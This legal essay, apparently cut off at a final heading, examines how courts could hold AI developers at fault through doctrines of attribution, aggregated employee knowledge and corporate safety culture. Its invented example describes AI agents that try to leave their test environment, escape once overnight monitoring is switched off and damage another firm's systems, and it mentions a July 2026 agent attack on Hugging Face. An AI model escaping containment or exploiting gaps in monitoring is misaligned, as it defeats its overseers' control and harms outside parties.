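# Safety culture at AI developers as a legal basis for organisational fault

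## The problem of blaming an organisation

Organisational fault is blame an organisation bears for how it runs, whether or not any individual in it is to blame. Courts have made companies pay for their employees' wrongs, and fined them for crimes, for well over a century. But most serious legal wrongs require a state of mind, and a company has no mind of its own. Courts usually solve this by treating one person's state of mind as the company's. This works when a manager pays a bribe, but it works badly when the harm results from the work of many people who each knew a little, which is how large technical organisations tend to fail.

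Developers of advanced AI are large technical organisations in which different teams build a model, test it, secure the computers it runs on and decide when to release it. The model can also do damage by acting on its own. If it does, and no single employee had a guilty mind, a court needs some other ground for finding the developer at fault. One candidate is the developer's safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation weighs safety against its other aims. How much a court would need to rely on culture depends on how far the existing rules already reach.

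### An invented case

An AI developer is testing a new model, which runs as a set of agents (copies that carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions). The test environment should be cut off from the outside world, but Engineer A knows that it can reach the internet. Engineer B knows that the model has tried to leave the environment. Engineer C knows that the team switched off overnight monitoring to meet a launch date. None of them knows what the other two know. Staff bonuses depend on launches, and managers closed two earlier warnings about the tests without acting on them. One night the agents get out and damage another firm's computer systems.

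Anyone who knew all three facts would have seen the danger, but each engineer has a fairly good excuse. A assumed the monitors would catch anything odd, B assumed the walls were sound, and C assumed a sealed-off model could go unwatched for a few nights. Real incidents are messier, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Fault elements and attribution

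The fault element of a legal wrong is the state of mind or lack of care that the wrong requires. The Australian law firm Allens names four: intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Their exact definitions vary between countries, but the outline is much the same:

- A person *intends* a result when they mean to bring it about.
- A person *knows* a fact when they are aware that it is so.
- A person is *reckless* when they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason.
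- A person is *negligent* when they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Criminal courts usually want a gross failure, where a civil court will accept an ordinary one.

Intention, knowledge and recklessness all describe something in a person's head. Negligence does not, since a court can find it by comparing what someone did with what they should have done. (A few offences, which lawyers call strict liability offences, have no fault element at all.)

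Attribution rules determine whose acts or thoughts legally count as a company's. Without such a rule, the sentence "the developer knew" has no legal meaning. The United States and England have adopted very different attribution rules.

### Respondeat superior

Under the US rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule began as a way to compensate victims, and the US Supreme Court extended it to federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that one Detroit dealer would pay only 18 cents, so that he would not ship his sugar by water, and the railroad refunded the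 difference. Federal law banned such rebates, and the trial court fined the company $108,000.

The railroad objected that neither its board nor its stockholders had authorised a crime, and that the fine would fall on innocent people. The Court answered mostly on practical grounds. Rebates profited the companies, and the ban had failed while only individuals faced punishment. The Court therefore saw no good reason why corporations should not answer for "the knowledge and purposes of their agents". The statute in that case contained a clause treating an employee's act as the carrier's. The American legal scholar Robert Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, describes how lower courts then applied the rule to statutes with no such clause, and how the Supreme Court had accepted it as general by 1943. Courts have also weakened the benefit requirement, asking only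 whether the company could have gained.

The standard complaint is that this form of liability is too broad. When an employee commits a crime, a company that forbade it, trained its staff against it and enforced the ban is as guilty as one that never cared. The rule also discourages spending on compliance, which tends to uncover offences for which the company is then liable. Thomas accepts these criticisms but thinks prosecutors have mostly limited the harm by publishing detailed guidelines on when they will decline to prosecute.

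Thomas himself objects that the rule is also too narrow. It attributes an employee's guilt to the company, so it doesn't apply when different people each supply one element of the offence and no single employee is guilty. He argues that this leaves out the cases in which people most readily blame the organisation itself, and that the gap grows as companies hand decisions to machine learning systems.

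The invented case has this problem. Suppose the offence is recklessly damaging another firm's computers. Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk, but A, B and C each knew only of something that looked tolerable by itself. Unless a court adds their knowledge together, which few American courts have been willing to do, there is no recklessness to attribute to the organisation. The AI agents cannot supply it either, because software cannot commit crimes.

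A civil claim for negligence achieves more. If the employee who switched off the monitoring was careless and this caused the damage, the developer is liable, just as it would be for a careless delivery driver. The outside firm may well recover its losses this way. But the finding would concern one employee's carelessness, and the court need not consider the bonuses or the closed warnings.

In a second case, the developer pays no launch bonuses and follows up every warning, but one engineer learns all three facts, hides them, and lets the test run so that the product ships on time. Respondeat superior makes that developer criminally liable. The rule can therefore convict a careful company and fail to convict a careless one, which is a strange result for anyone who thinks corporate guilt should depend on how a company behaves.

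### The identification doctrine

English criminal law long relied on the identification doctrine, under which only the minds of a company's most senior people count as the company's mind. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a Tesco shop in Northwich had a poster in its window offering giant packets of Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant refilled the shelf with packets at the normal price of 3s. 11d. and told nobody. The manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in his check book without looking at the shelf. A pensioner had to pay the full price, and complained.

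Misleading price offers were an offence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, but a defendant had a defence if it proved that the offence was due to "another person" and that it had itself used all due diligence. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the manager of Tesco's Northwich shop could be "another person". Lord Reid reasoned that a company must act through people, some of whom act as the company rather than merely for it. These are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has delegated part of its functions with full discretion. Subordinates who follow orders are not the company, even if they have some freedom in how they follow them. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between the Northwich manager and the Tesco board, which had kept control throughout.

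The Lords examined how Tesco was organised because due diligence was part of the statutory defence. The magistrates had found a proper system of training and inspection, and Lord Reid warned that magistrates should not accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". Most serious offences contain no such defence, so the identification doctrine leaves a prosecutor with only the question of which senior person had the guilty mind.

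The doctrine favours large firms. In a small firm the owner runs and knows everything, so the owner's guilt is the firm's. In a large firm the people who know what happened are many layers below those whose guilt counts as the firm's. Hansard (1971) records that, within six weeks of the judgment, an MP complained that nobody had imagined a large business could escape by blaming one of its managers. The minister saw no significant effect on the Act, but for crime in general the MP was closer to the truth. In 2010 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, said the doctrine can make it "impossibly difficult" to convict large companies of some serious crimes, as quoted in the law firm Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* (2022). The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* says that in practice the doctrine covers only a small number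 of directors and senior managers.

Judges loosened the doctrine once, in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Meridian's chief investment officer had used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a listed company, as part of a scheme to get at that company's money. New Zealand law required an investor who knew that it held such a stake to give notice of it. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know about the stake. Lord Hoffmann held that the officer's knowledge counted as Meridian's. He reasoned that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count as the company's. The company's constitution and the ordinary law of agency usually supply those rules, but where they would defeat the purpose of a statute, a court must work out a special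 rule for that statute. The notice duty would be useless if a company could avoid it by not telling its board, so the relevant knowledge was that of the person who bought the stake.

Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, remarks that any modern discussion of corporate attribution begins with this analysis, and the speaker in the 2015 Denning Lecture (Lincoln's Inn, 2018) credited it with displacing the phrase "directing mind and will". The criminal courts were slower to abandon the phrase. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) traces a series of decisions that narrowed the test, ending with Barclays in 2018, when a court held that, on the facts, the bank's chief executive and finance chief were not its directing mind.

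Parliament has since made organisations guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. Slaughter and May, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), point out that a company can be liable even if it did not benefit from the offence, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. In May 2026 they also noted that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the version of this test that had applied to economic crime since 2023.

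None of these rules would make the developer in the invented case liable. A, B and C are engineers, so under Lord Reid's test they are not the company. The directors who approved launch bonuses are senior enough, but approving bonuses did not make them aware that a model may break out of its test environment. *Meridian* might help with a narrower duty. If a statute required developers to report escape attempts they knew of, a court could well treat B's knowledge as the developer's, because the duty would otherwise achieve little. B's knowledge is only a third of what a court would need to find recklessness, however. The 2026 Act covers people like the head of testing, but it would not make the developer liable either, because one senior manager must still have committed the whole offence.

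### Where safety culture comes from

Both traditional rules depend on finding an individual at fault. Accident investigators also tended to look for one until the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, popularised the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year. In 1991 it defined the term, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give nuclear safety the attention its importance deserves, ahead of everything else. A year later the group revised its account of the accident. The first version had mostly blamed the operators' violations, but the new one gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as in the control room.

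Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what employees say in surveys about the priority given to safety, and researchers use it as a measurable sign of the culture. The idea is older than Chernobyl; the psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed Israeli factory workers in 1980. A written policy records what the company has promised. Many AI developers publish one as a safety framework, which sets out how they find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Culture, climate and policy can differ. The developer in the invented case might have a framework that promises round-the-clock monitoring and staff who say in surveys that safety comes first, and still have managers who close warnings unread when a launch is near. Lord Reid had the same worry about a paper scheme in an older setting.

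### Three legal uses of culture

A company's culture can itself be the basis for finding it at fault. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, one way to prove a company's fault is to show that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. On this approach, the prosecutor would set out to prove the bonuses and the closed warnings as evidence of that culture, and would not need to show that any one engineer knew everything.

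More often, culture is evidence of some other fault. Allens say that weak compliance structures can support a finding that a company authorised or permitted an offence, and that adequate ones weigh against it. The closed warnings might suggest that a particular manager saw the danger and ignored it, or that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The court would still have to find that the manager knew or that the developer was careless, and a developer can have a bad culture without anyone having known of the danger.

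Culture can also affect the penalty or the decision to prosecute. The US Sentencing Guidelines let a judge reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. Slaughter and May expect British prosecutors applying the 2026 Act to consider whether a company had working whistleblowing and escalation procedures. This is the least controversial use of culture, but it doesn't help the outside firm's complaint against the developer, because a judge considers the penalty only after finding the company liable on some other ground.

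## Adding together what employees knew

No single engineer in the invented case knew enough to be guilty, but the three of them together knew everything that mattered. A court could add up their knowledge and treat the total as the developer's. Lawyers call this aggregation, and the American version is the collective knowledge doctrine. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A company can learn things only through its people, so whatever an employee learns on the job, the company knows.
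2. A, B and C each learned one of the three facts on the job, so the developer knew each fact.
3. If the developer knew each fact, it knew all three together.
4. Anyone who knows all three together knows that the test is dangerous.
5. The developer ran the test anyway, so it had the guilty mind that the offence requires.

The argument starts with ordinary respondeat superior, which attributes to a company what each employee learns in the course of their work. Aggregation goes further and treats the company as knowing those facts together. A person who knows several facts connects them almost automatically, but in a company nobody may connect them unless that is part of someone's job. The usual reason for aggregating anyway is practical, since a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing its work so finely that no employee understood what was going on.

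Establishing a guilty mind, rather than just knowledge, requires a further doctrine, which lawyers sometimes call collective intent. Courts have been much less willing to accept it.

### Bank of New England

Aggregation's standing in American law comes mostly from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government within fifteen days, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena.

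The bank argued that the reporting rule did not cover several small cheques cashed together, and that any failure to report was a mistake. So the jury had to decide whether the bank had known about the duty and had wilfully ignored it. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew if any one employee knew, in the course of their work, that these withdrawals were reportable. The jurors could also add together what different employees knew. If A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all".

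Jurors could also find wilfulness in two ways, either because one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or because the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told them to decide whether the bank had been indifferent by looking at its efforts to teach staff the law, its checks on whether they obeyed it, its response to warnings, and how it carried out its stated policies. Much of the same evidence would be used today in an argument about a company's culture, though the judge did not use that word.

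The bank objected that the judge's instruction invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communication, which is only carelessness. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that the sum of those compartments is what the company knows about an operation. It called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank organised this way.

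The jury in this leading case on aggregation probably did not need to add together what employees knew, because several of them probably knew enough individually. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because he was "a good customer". If the jurors believed Wong, Murphy's state of mind was enough to convict the bank by respondeat superior, at least for that withdrawal. However, the jury acquitted Murphy herself of aiding the bank's failure to report, so it is hard to say what it made of her. An internal memo had also told head tellers and branch managers in May 1983 to add up a customer's transactions in a day, and a single teller took all the cheques at each withdrawal.

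### Knowledge without intent

The American lawyers Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, use an example to distinguish collective knowledge from collective intent. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest. A colleague knows of a conflict but does not know about the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knew that it had made the statement and knew the facts that made it false. Under collective intent, the company would also have lied knowingly and wilfully, although neither employee had lied.

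Courts generally reject this second step, according to Nyquist and colleagues. They work for a firm that defends companies and they welcome limits on corporate liability, but they have good authority for this claim. In 1988 a federal judge in New York accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but denied that it can have a culpable state of mind that no employee has. The worry is that companies would otherwise be easier to find guilty than people.

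The appeals courts have been wary even of collective knowledge in cases under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly bill the government on false grounds. In the Fourth Circuit's *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003), the company had passed on a subcontractor's certificate that there was no conflict of interest. The jury had enough evidence to find that a manager named Smith knew this was false, because someone from the subcontractor had helped to prepare confidential bidding papers. The government wanted the jury to be allowed to combine what everyone at Westinghouse knew. The court saw no need for that, and described the doctrine as piecing together scraps of "innocent" knowledge.

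Westinghouse argued for the opposite rule, under which one person had to know about both the conflict and the certificate. The judges rejected this too, because companies would then set up certifying offices whose staff knew nothing about conflicts. It was enough that Smith alone knew all the facts that made the certificate false, even if a colleague submitted it. This middle position seems sensible, but it would not help the firm that the AI agents damaged, because no single engineer knew enough to see the danger.

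The fullest rejection of aggregation came from the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, in a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC for work on recycling radioactively contaminated material and required it to disclose conflicts of interest. SAIC also worked for businesses with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine everything SAIC's employees and agents had learned on the job, and to find that the company acted knowingly if this gave "a reasonably complete picture" of the false claims. The government won about $6.5 million in penalties and tripled damages at trial.

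The D.C. Circuit set that award aside but upheld a finding that SAIC had broken its contract. The judge's instruction allowed the jury to find SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the other business, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That amounted to punishing it for "negligence or mistake by another name".

The government had relied on *Bank of New England*, but the judges said it did not apply because proof of intent in that case had depended on specific employees. They also said that the False Claims Act already deals with companies that divide up knowledge, because it defines "knowing" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a jury may find that it was reckless or deliberately ignorant. The court therefore refused to add together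 what different employees knew, but was willing to let a jury draw conclusions from a company's "systems and structure". That may be the more useful part of the decision for a theory of organisational fault.

### The San Bruno prosecution

Prosecutors had their best chance to establish collective intent in the case against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in September 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors charged the company, but no employee, with knowingly and wilfully violating federal pipeline safety rules. They told the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, that it could rely on "the actions of all of its employees" rather than on any one person's guilt.

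PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees to prove that a company acted wilfully. In December 2015 the judge refused. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he stressed that the prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information. The grand jury could consider whether the combined conduct of employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it showed that the company had violated it wilfully. Some commentators took the ruling as the first endorsement of collective intent in decades.

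At trial, the judge applied a stricter rule, telling the jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In August 2016 the jury convicted the company of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the federal investigation into the explosion. The conviction is therefore not a precedent for collective intent, but it does show that prosecutors can satisfy the individual test without putting an individual on trial.

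Nyquist and colleagues think the 2015 ruling applies narrowly. It drew on older decisions in which a regulation imposed a specific duty to act, courts read "wilfully" to include reckless disregard or plain indifference, and the facts suggested more than an innocent mistake. A charge that an AI developer breached a statutory duty to monitor its tests might fit that pattern, but a general charge of damaging computers would not.

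Federal prosecutors have become less interested in such theories since then. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that prosecutors enforcing the foreign bribery law should focus on individual misconduct rather than collective knowledge. Under guidelines issued that month, prosecutors should not "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In December 2025 Galeotti and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's.

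Galeotti allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the policy before the time limit for bringing a case runs out. The policy also doesn't bind courts or private claimants. Nyquist and colleagues warn that prosecutors could stop relying on collective knowledge and instead cite a company's own policies as evidence of its state of mind. For now, though, the US seems unlikely to prosecute a developer based on the combined knowledge of A, B and C.

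### The English refusals

English courts never let aggregation go that far. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized. The official inquiry by Mr Justice Sheen found that the directors had no proper understanding of their duty to manage the ships safely. Sheen also plainly blamed the organisation itself, writing that from top to bottom "the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness" (quoted by Francis Kean in the magazine *Personnel Today*).

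Prosecutors charged the ferry's owners, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, which put the number of deaths at 192, reported that the judge ruled there was too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution then dropped the cases against the other two. Under the identification doctrine, the company could be guilty only if a senior person was, and the evidence didn't show that any was. Sheen's findings about how the directors ran the company could not make up for that lack of evidence.

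Lord Justice Bingham had already rejected aggregation in an earlier hearing about the inquest. He said that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another, and that a case against a company needs evidence of guilt "on the part of the corporation as such". He also required proof against the people who embodied the company, so in practice prosecutors still had to find one guilty senior person, even though the quoted words, read alone, might seem to allow a case based on how the company was run.

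Prosecutors tried again after a rail crash at Southall, west London, in September 1997. A high-speed train ran through a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 151. The train had two devices meant to stop it from passing a red signal. Both were off, and the driver, who knew this, was alone in the cab. The trial judge ruled that the train company could be guilty of manslaughter only through the guilt of an individual. The company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence instead, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management".

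In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether that ruling was right. Manslaughter by gross negligence is about conduct, and the judges agreed that a jury can convict without any evidence of the defendant's state of mind. Aggregation should have been easiest here, since a court would only be adding up poor conduct, without having to combine several people's thoughts into one state of mind. Counsel for the Attorney General suggested that a series of minor management failures might together amount to gross negligence. The judges rejected this and held that a company was guilty only if an identified individual's gross negligence counted as its own.

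They cited legal authority for this, including Bingham's remark, and noted that the Law Commission also opposed aggregation. But they did not really explain why several small failures in one safety system cannot add up to a large one. They thought any change was a matter for Parliament, which passed a corporate manslaughter statute in 2007. Australia's Criminal Code also lets a court add up the careless conduct of several employees.

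### Narrower versions

Scholars disagree on how widely American courts accept aggregation. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, writes that most federal appeals courts look for a single employee with all the necessary knowledge. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, writes that most have adopted the collective knowledge doctrine. Elliott adds that courts rarely apply it, so the disagreement may matter less than it seems.

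On the broadest reading, a court may add together everything a company's employees know. Elliott illustrates the problem with a tax preparation firm whose employee unknowingly files a return containing false information. If a colleague who was off sick that day knew the information was false, then on this reading the firm knowingly filed a false return. Any large company will have some combination of employees who between them know something damning, and larger companies will have more such combinations.

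In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the broad version was a misreading, because *Bank of New England* and the cases before it added up knowledge only where there was also wilful blindness. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding knowledge that could make one guilty. Elliott objects that this makes little sense for a company as a whole, since a company that already has the sum of its employees' knowledge can't also be avoiding it. The objection is fair for the company as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a manager who arranges things so as not to find out. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch has proposed a rule for a related group, managers who block information from reaching others.

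Diamantis thinks that courts go wrong by treating either all of a company's scattered information as knowledge or none of it. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars, you have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Companies are often in the same position.

He would use a sliding test with two factors, effort and obviousness. Effort is how much work the company would have needed to manage the information properly. Obviousness is how well similar companies would have done with the same information. A fact would count as known if it would have taken little effort to piece together and most competitors would have spotted it.

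This explains much of what seems unfair about the tax example. But a person who could easily have worked something out, and did not, is usually careless rather than knowing. Diamantis's test therefore comes close to treating a company's carelessness as knowledge, which worried the judges in the SAIC case. He would answer that the law needs a concept of knowledge suited to companies, and that it should encourage them to handle information well.

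Elliott, a law student at the University of Chicago, takes a similar idea from management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves. Every organisation has people who do the work and some function that checks them, and the checkers cannot take in everything. A thermostat registers only whether a room is too hot or too cold, which is enough to control the heating, but a bank's checking function must be able to notice what the law requires the bank to report. On Elliott's test, a court should add up employees' knowledge when the company's checking function was too crude to take in the information the law required.

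Elliott applies this test to the Bank of New England by assuming that no teller saw a whole withdrawal. The judgment contradicts that assumption, but the test does not depend on the example. It works best where a regulation specifies exactly what a company must find out. For a general offence such as fraud, he would have courts consider the best practice of similar firms, how often the same kind of crime got past the company's checks, and how easily the company could have fixed those checks.

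He presents this as an alternative to broad evidence about corporate culture, which he considers tenuous. But he also wants courts to ask how a company usually implements its policies, which is much of what people call safety culture.

### Putting a number on what a company knows

A company that can search all its emails and chats with a language model can usually find facts more easily than one that keeps paper files in a basement. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure this difference. He borrows the theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or phone can form part of a person's mind, and treats a company's databases and AI systems as part of its mind in the same way. On this view, a company knows a fact to the extent that it can establish it quickly and reliably.

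He gives each way of finding something out a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau} \times (1 - \varepsilon)$$

Here $T$ is the expected duration of the search, for example in hours, and $\tau$ is a reference time that suits the context. The first part of the formula shrinks as the search gets slower, and the second shrinks as $\varepsilon$, the total chance of error, grows. Errors can enter when the system retrieves documents, when a model summarises them, and when a person or system checks the answer. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding them at each stage. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and if that reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

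Suppose the three engineers had each mentioned their fact in the developer's chat system, and finding and combining the messages would take two hours. With a reference time of eight hours, the speed term is 0.8. If the stages have error rates of 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the chance of a sound answer is about 0.81, and multiplying this by the speed term gives a score of about 0.65.

Perrier uses the scores to distinguish actual from constructive knowledge. A company has actual knowledge of a fact if it ran a good enough procedure and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it ought to have known, if a good enough procedure was available and it didn't run it. In the example, the developer had at most constructive knowledge, since nobody ran the search. Perrier also proposes an index for the whole company, the share of legally important facts,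 weighted by importance, that it could establish to the required standard. A persistently low index would be evidence that the board had not set up a reasonable information system.

The score depends heavily on choices that the formula does not settle, including which reference time is right and which facts are important enough to go into the index. In the chat example, the developer would not count as knowing of the danger if the threshold were 0.7. If the court chose a reference time of 24 hours instead of eight, the score would rise to 0.75 and the developer would count as knowing at the same threshold. Perrier points out that errors may not be independent, in which case someone has to measure them jointly.

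Perrier's score measures how well a company could establish a claim, so it should not depend on whether the claim is true. Yet in his example of a medical device with too many failures, he treats a low score for the claim "the device is safe" as showing that the claim is false. By his own definitions, it should show only that the company couldn't establish the claim.

The other problem is that a search finds an answer only if somebody thinks to ask the question. Asking "can the model escape tonight while nobody is watching?" may take two hours, but nobody in the invented case thought to ask. Whether staff ask such questions depends on their habits and incentives, which no search score measures.

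### What aggregation gives the invented case

If a court adds up what A, B and C knew, and accepts that a company knows what those combined facts plainly imply, then the developer knew that the test was dangerous. This would help the outside firm, particularly if a statute penalised running a test known to be unsafe.

Adding together what employees knew falls short of recklessness, and further short of intent. Aggregation gives the developer a kind of awareness of the risk, but recklessness also requires a decision to take that risk, and nobody at the developer weighed the danger and went ahead. To call the sum of the engineers' separate decisions reckless, a court would have to accept collective intent or something very like it, which American appeals courts have mostly refused to do. An English court would not add up the employees' knowledge at all unless a statute required it.

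The launch bonuses and closed warnings help to explain why nobody put the three facts together, which affects how much blame the developer deserves. In a company that investigates every warning, the facts might stay apart because someone was off sick. At the invented developer, the way the company was run discouraged anyone from putting them together. Unlimited aggregation leaves out this difference and leads to the same finding in both companies, since their employees knew the same things.

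Under a law that counts disregard or indifference as fault, evidence of this kind could strongly support a finding of fault. A jury given the *Bank of New England* instruction could treat the closed warnings as flagrant indifference, and one following the SAIC decision could ask whether the developer's structure had kept the developer from learning the truth. Under an ordinary offence of recklessness, the same evidence would bear mainly on whether one of the managers who closed the warnings had guessed what was in them.

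## Statutes that treat culture as fault

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company's culture can establish its guilty mind, whereas the jury in the Bank of New England case could consider the bank's staff training and response to warnings only as evidence that it had acted wilfully. The officials who designed the Australian rule in 1993 thought the identification doctrine "unrealistically narrow" and wanted companies to answer for the policies and practices by which they actually operate. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), the rule has covered federal offences since December 2001, except where another statute displaces it.

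### Four routes to a guilty mind

Part 2.5 of the Code deals separately with what a company did and what it thought. Under section 12.2, anything that an employee, agent or officer does within the apparent scope of the job counts as the company's act. ("Agent" here means a person with authority to act for the company, so an AI agent almost certainly doesn't qualify.)

Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. A company has the fault element if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". There are four listed ways to prove this:

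- (a) The board of directors did the act with the necessary state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- (b) A "high managerial agent" did so. This is someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly stand for the company's policy.
- (c) A corporate culture existed that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the relevant provision".
- (d) The company failed to create and maintain a corporate culture that required compliance with that provision.

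Routes (a) and (b) stay close to the identification doctrine, while the culture routes, (c) and (d), depart from it. Corporate culture means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", either in the whole company or in the part of it where the relevant activity takes place. A company can defeat route (b) by proving that it exercised due diligence. It has no such defence to routes (c) and (d), although a working compliance programme would be evidence of what its culture was.

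### What a prosecutor must prove

Under route (c), the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular attitude or practice existed, and that it directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. A culture *directs* or *encourages* a breach if it pushes staff towards it, as when a manager pays people for skipping a legal check. *Led to* is plainly causal. *Tolerated* is the easiest to prove, because a company can tolerate breaches of a law without that tolerance having caused the one before the court. In every case the culture must relate to the law that the company broke, so general sloppiness is probably not enough.

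Route (d) has no causal wording. The prosecutor must prove that the company lacked a culture requiring compliance with the law in question, but need not prove that such a culture would have prevented the offence.

Section 12.3(4) lists two factors that are relevant to both routes. The first is whether a high managerial agent had previously authorised the same or a similar offence. The second is whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that a high managerial agent would have authorised or permitted it. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of an official guide to the Code, points out that prosecutors can use the second factor to show that a company's unwritten rules allowed conduct that its written rules prohibited. The kind of paper scheme Lord Reid described would not protect a company in that situation.

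The drafters gave an example in which workers know that they will lose their jobs unless they meet production schedules, and that they can meet the schedules only by taking the safety guards off their machines. No manager has told them to remove the guards. The company would be guilty of intentionally breaching safety law, and possibly of recklessly endangering its workers.

### Whether somebody must still be guilty

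In the drafters' example, the workers know they are removing the guards. The case is harder when nobody has a guilty mind, and the Code's meaning in that situation is disputed.

The Attorney-General's Department thinks that an individual must still have acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness. Section 12.3(1) refers to the "commission of the offence", and the second factor refers to the employee "who committed the offence", which both suggest that an individual committed it. On this reading, a bad culture lets a court attribute a junior employee's guilt to the company, which *Tesco* ruled out, but a bad culture is not enough without a guilty individual. The legal scholar Eric Colvin goes further and thinks the fault can lie in the culture "even though it is not present in any individual".

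The department's best argument is the example of a construction company that doesn't enforce its safety standards. A crane driver breaches them and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only gross negligence. But if a poor safety culture counted as a guilty mind, the company would seem to be guilty of murder on the same facts, and there would be no way to tell corporate intention from corporate carelessness.

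The Law Reform Commission answers that the distinctions survive, because the prosecution must show that the company's authorisation or permission amounted to whichever fault element the offence requires. That deals with the murder example, since a firm that neglects its safety standards has not permitted a killing. It is less helpful for distinguishing knowledge from recklessness in a company's culture when no individual there knew of the fact or was reckless about it. Colvin's reading seems workable for recklessness, because a jury can ask what risks the company habitually accepted, but it is hard to see what a jury would look for to establish knowledge of a specific fact.

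### Adding up carelessness

Section 12.4 has a separate rule for negligence, without this ambiguity. A company can be negligent even if no individual was, so long as its conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole", which means adding together the conduct of any number of employees. The English Court of Appeal refused to aggregate conduct in this way in the Southall case.

The section also lists two kinds of evidence: inadequate management, control or supervision, and failure to provide adequate systems "for conveying relevant information to relevant persons". The second closely fits the situation of engineers A, B and C.

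A company is negligent only if, in the face of a high risk, it fell so far short of reasonable care that it deserves criminal punishment. The department's *12.4 Negligence* adds that the comparison is with a reasonable company, so a firm cannot excuse itself by pointing to the limited abilities of its staff. The rule applies only to offences that a person can commit negligently, which excludes most serious federal offences.

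### A rule that almost nobody has used

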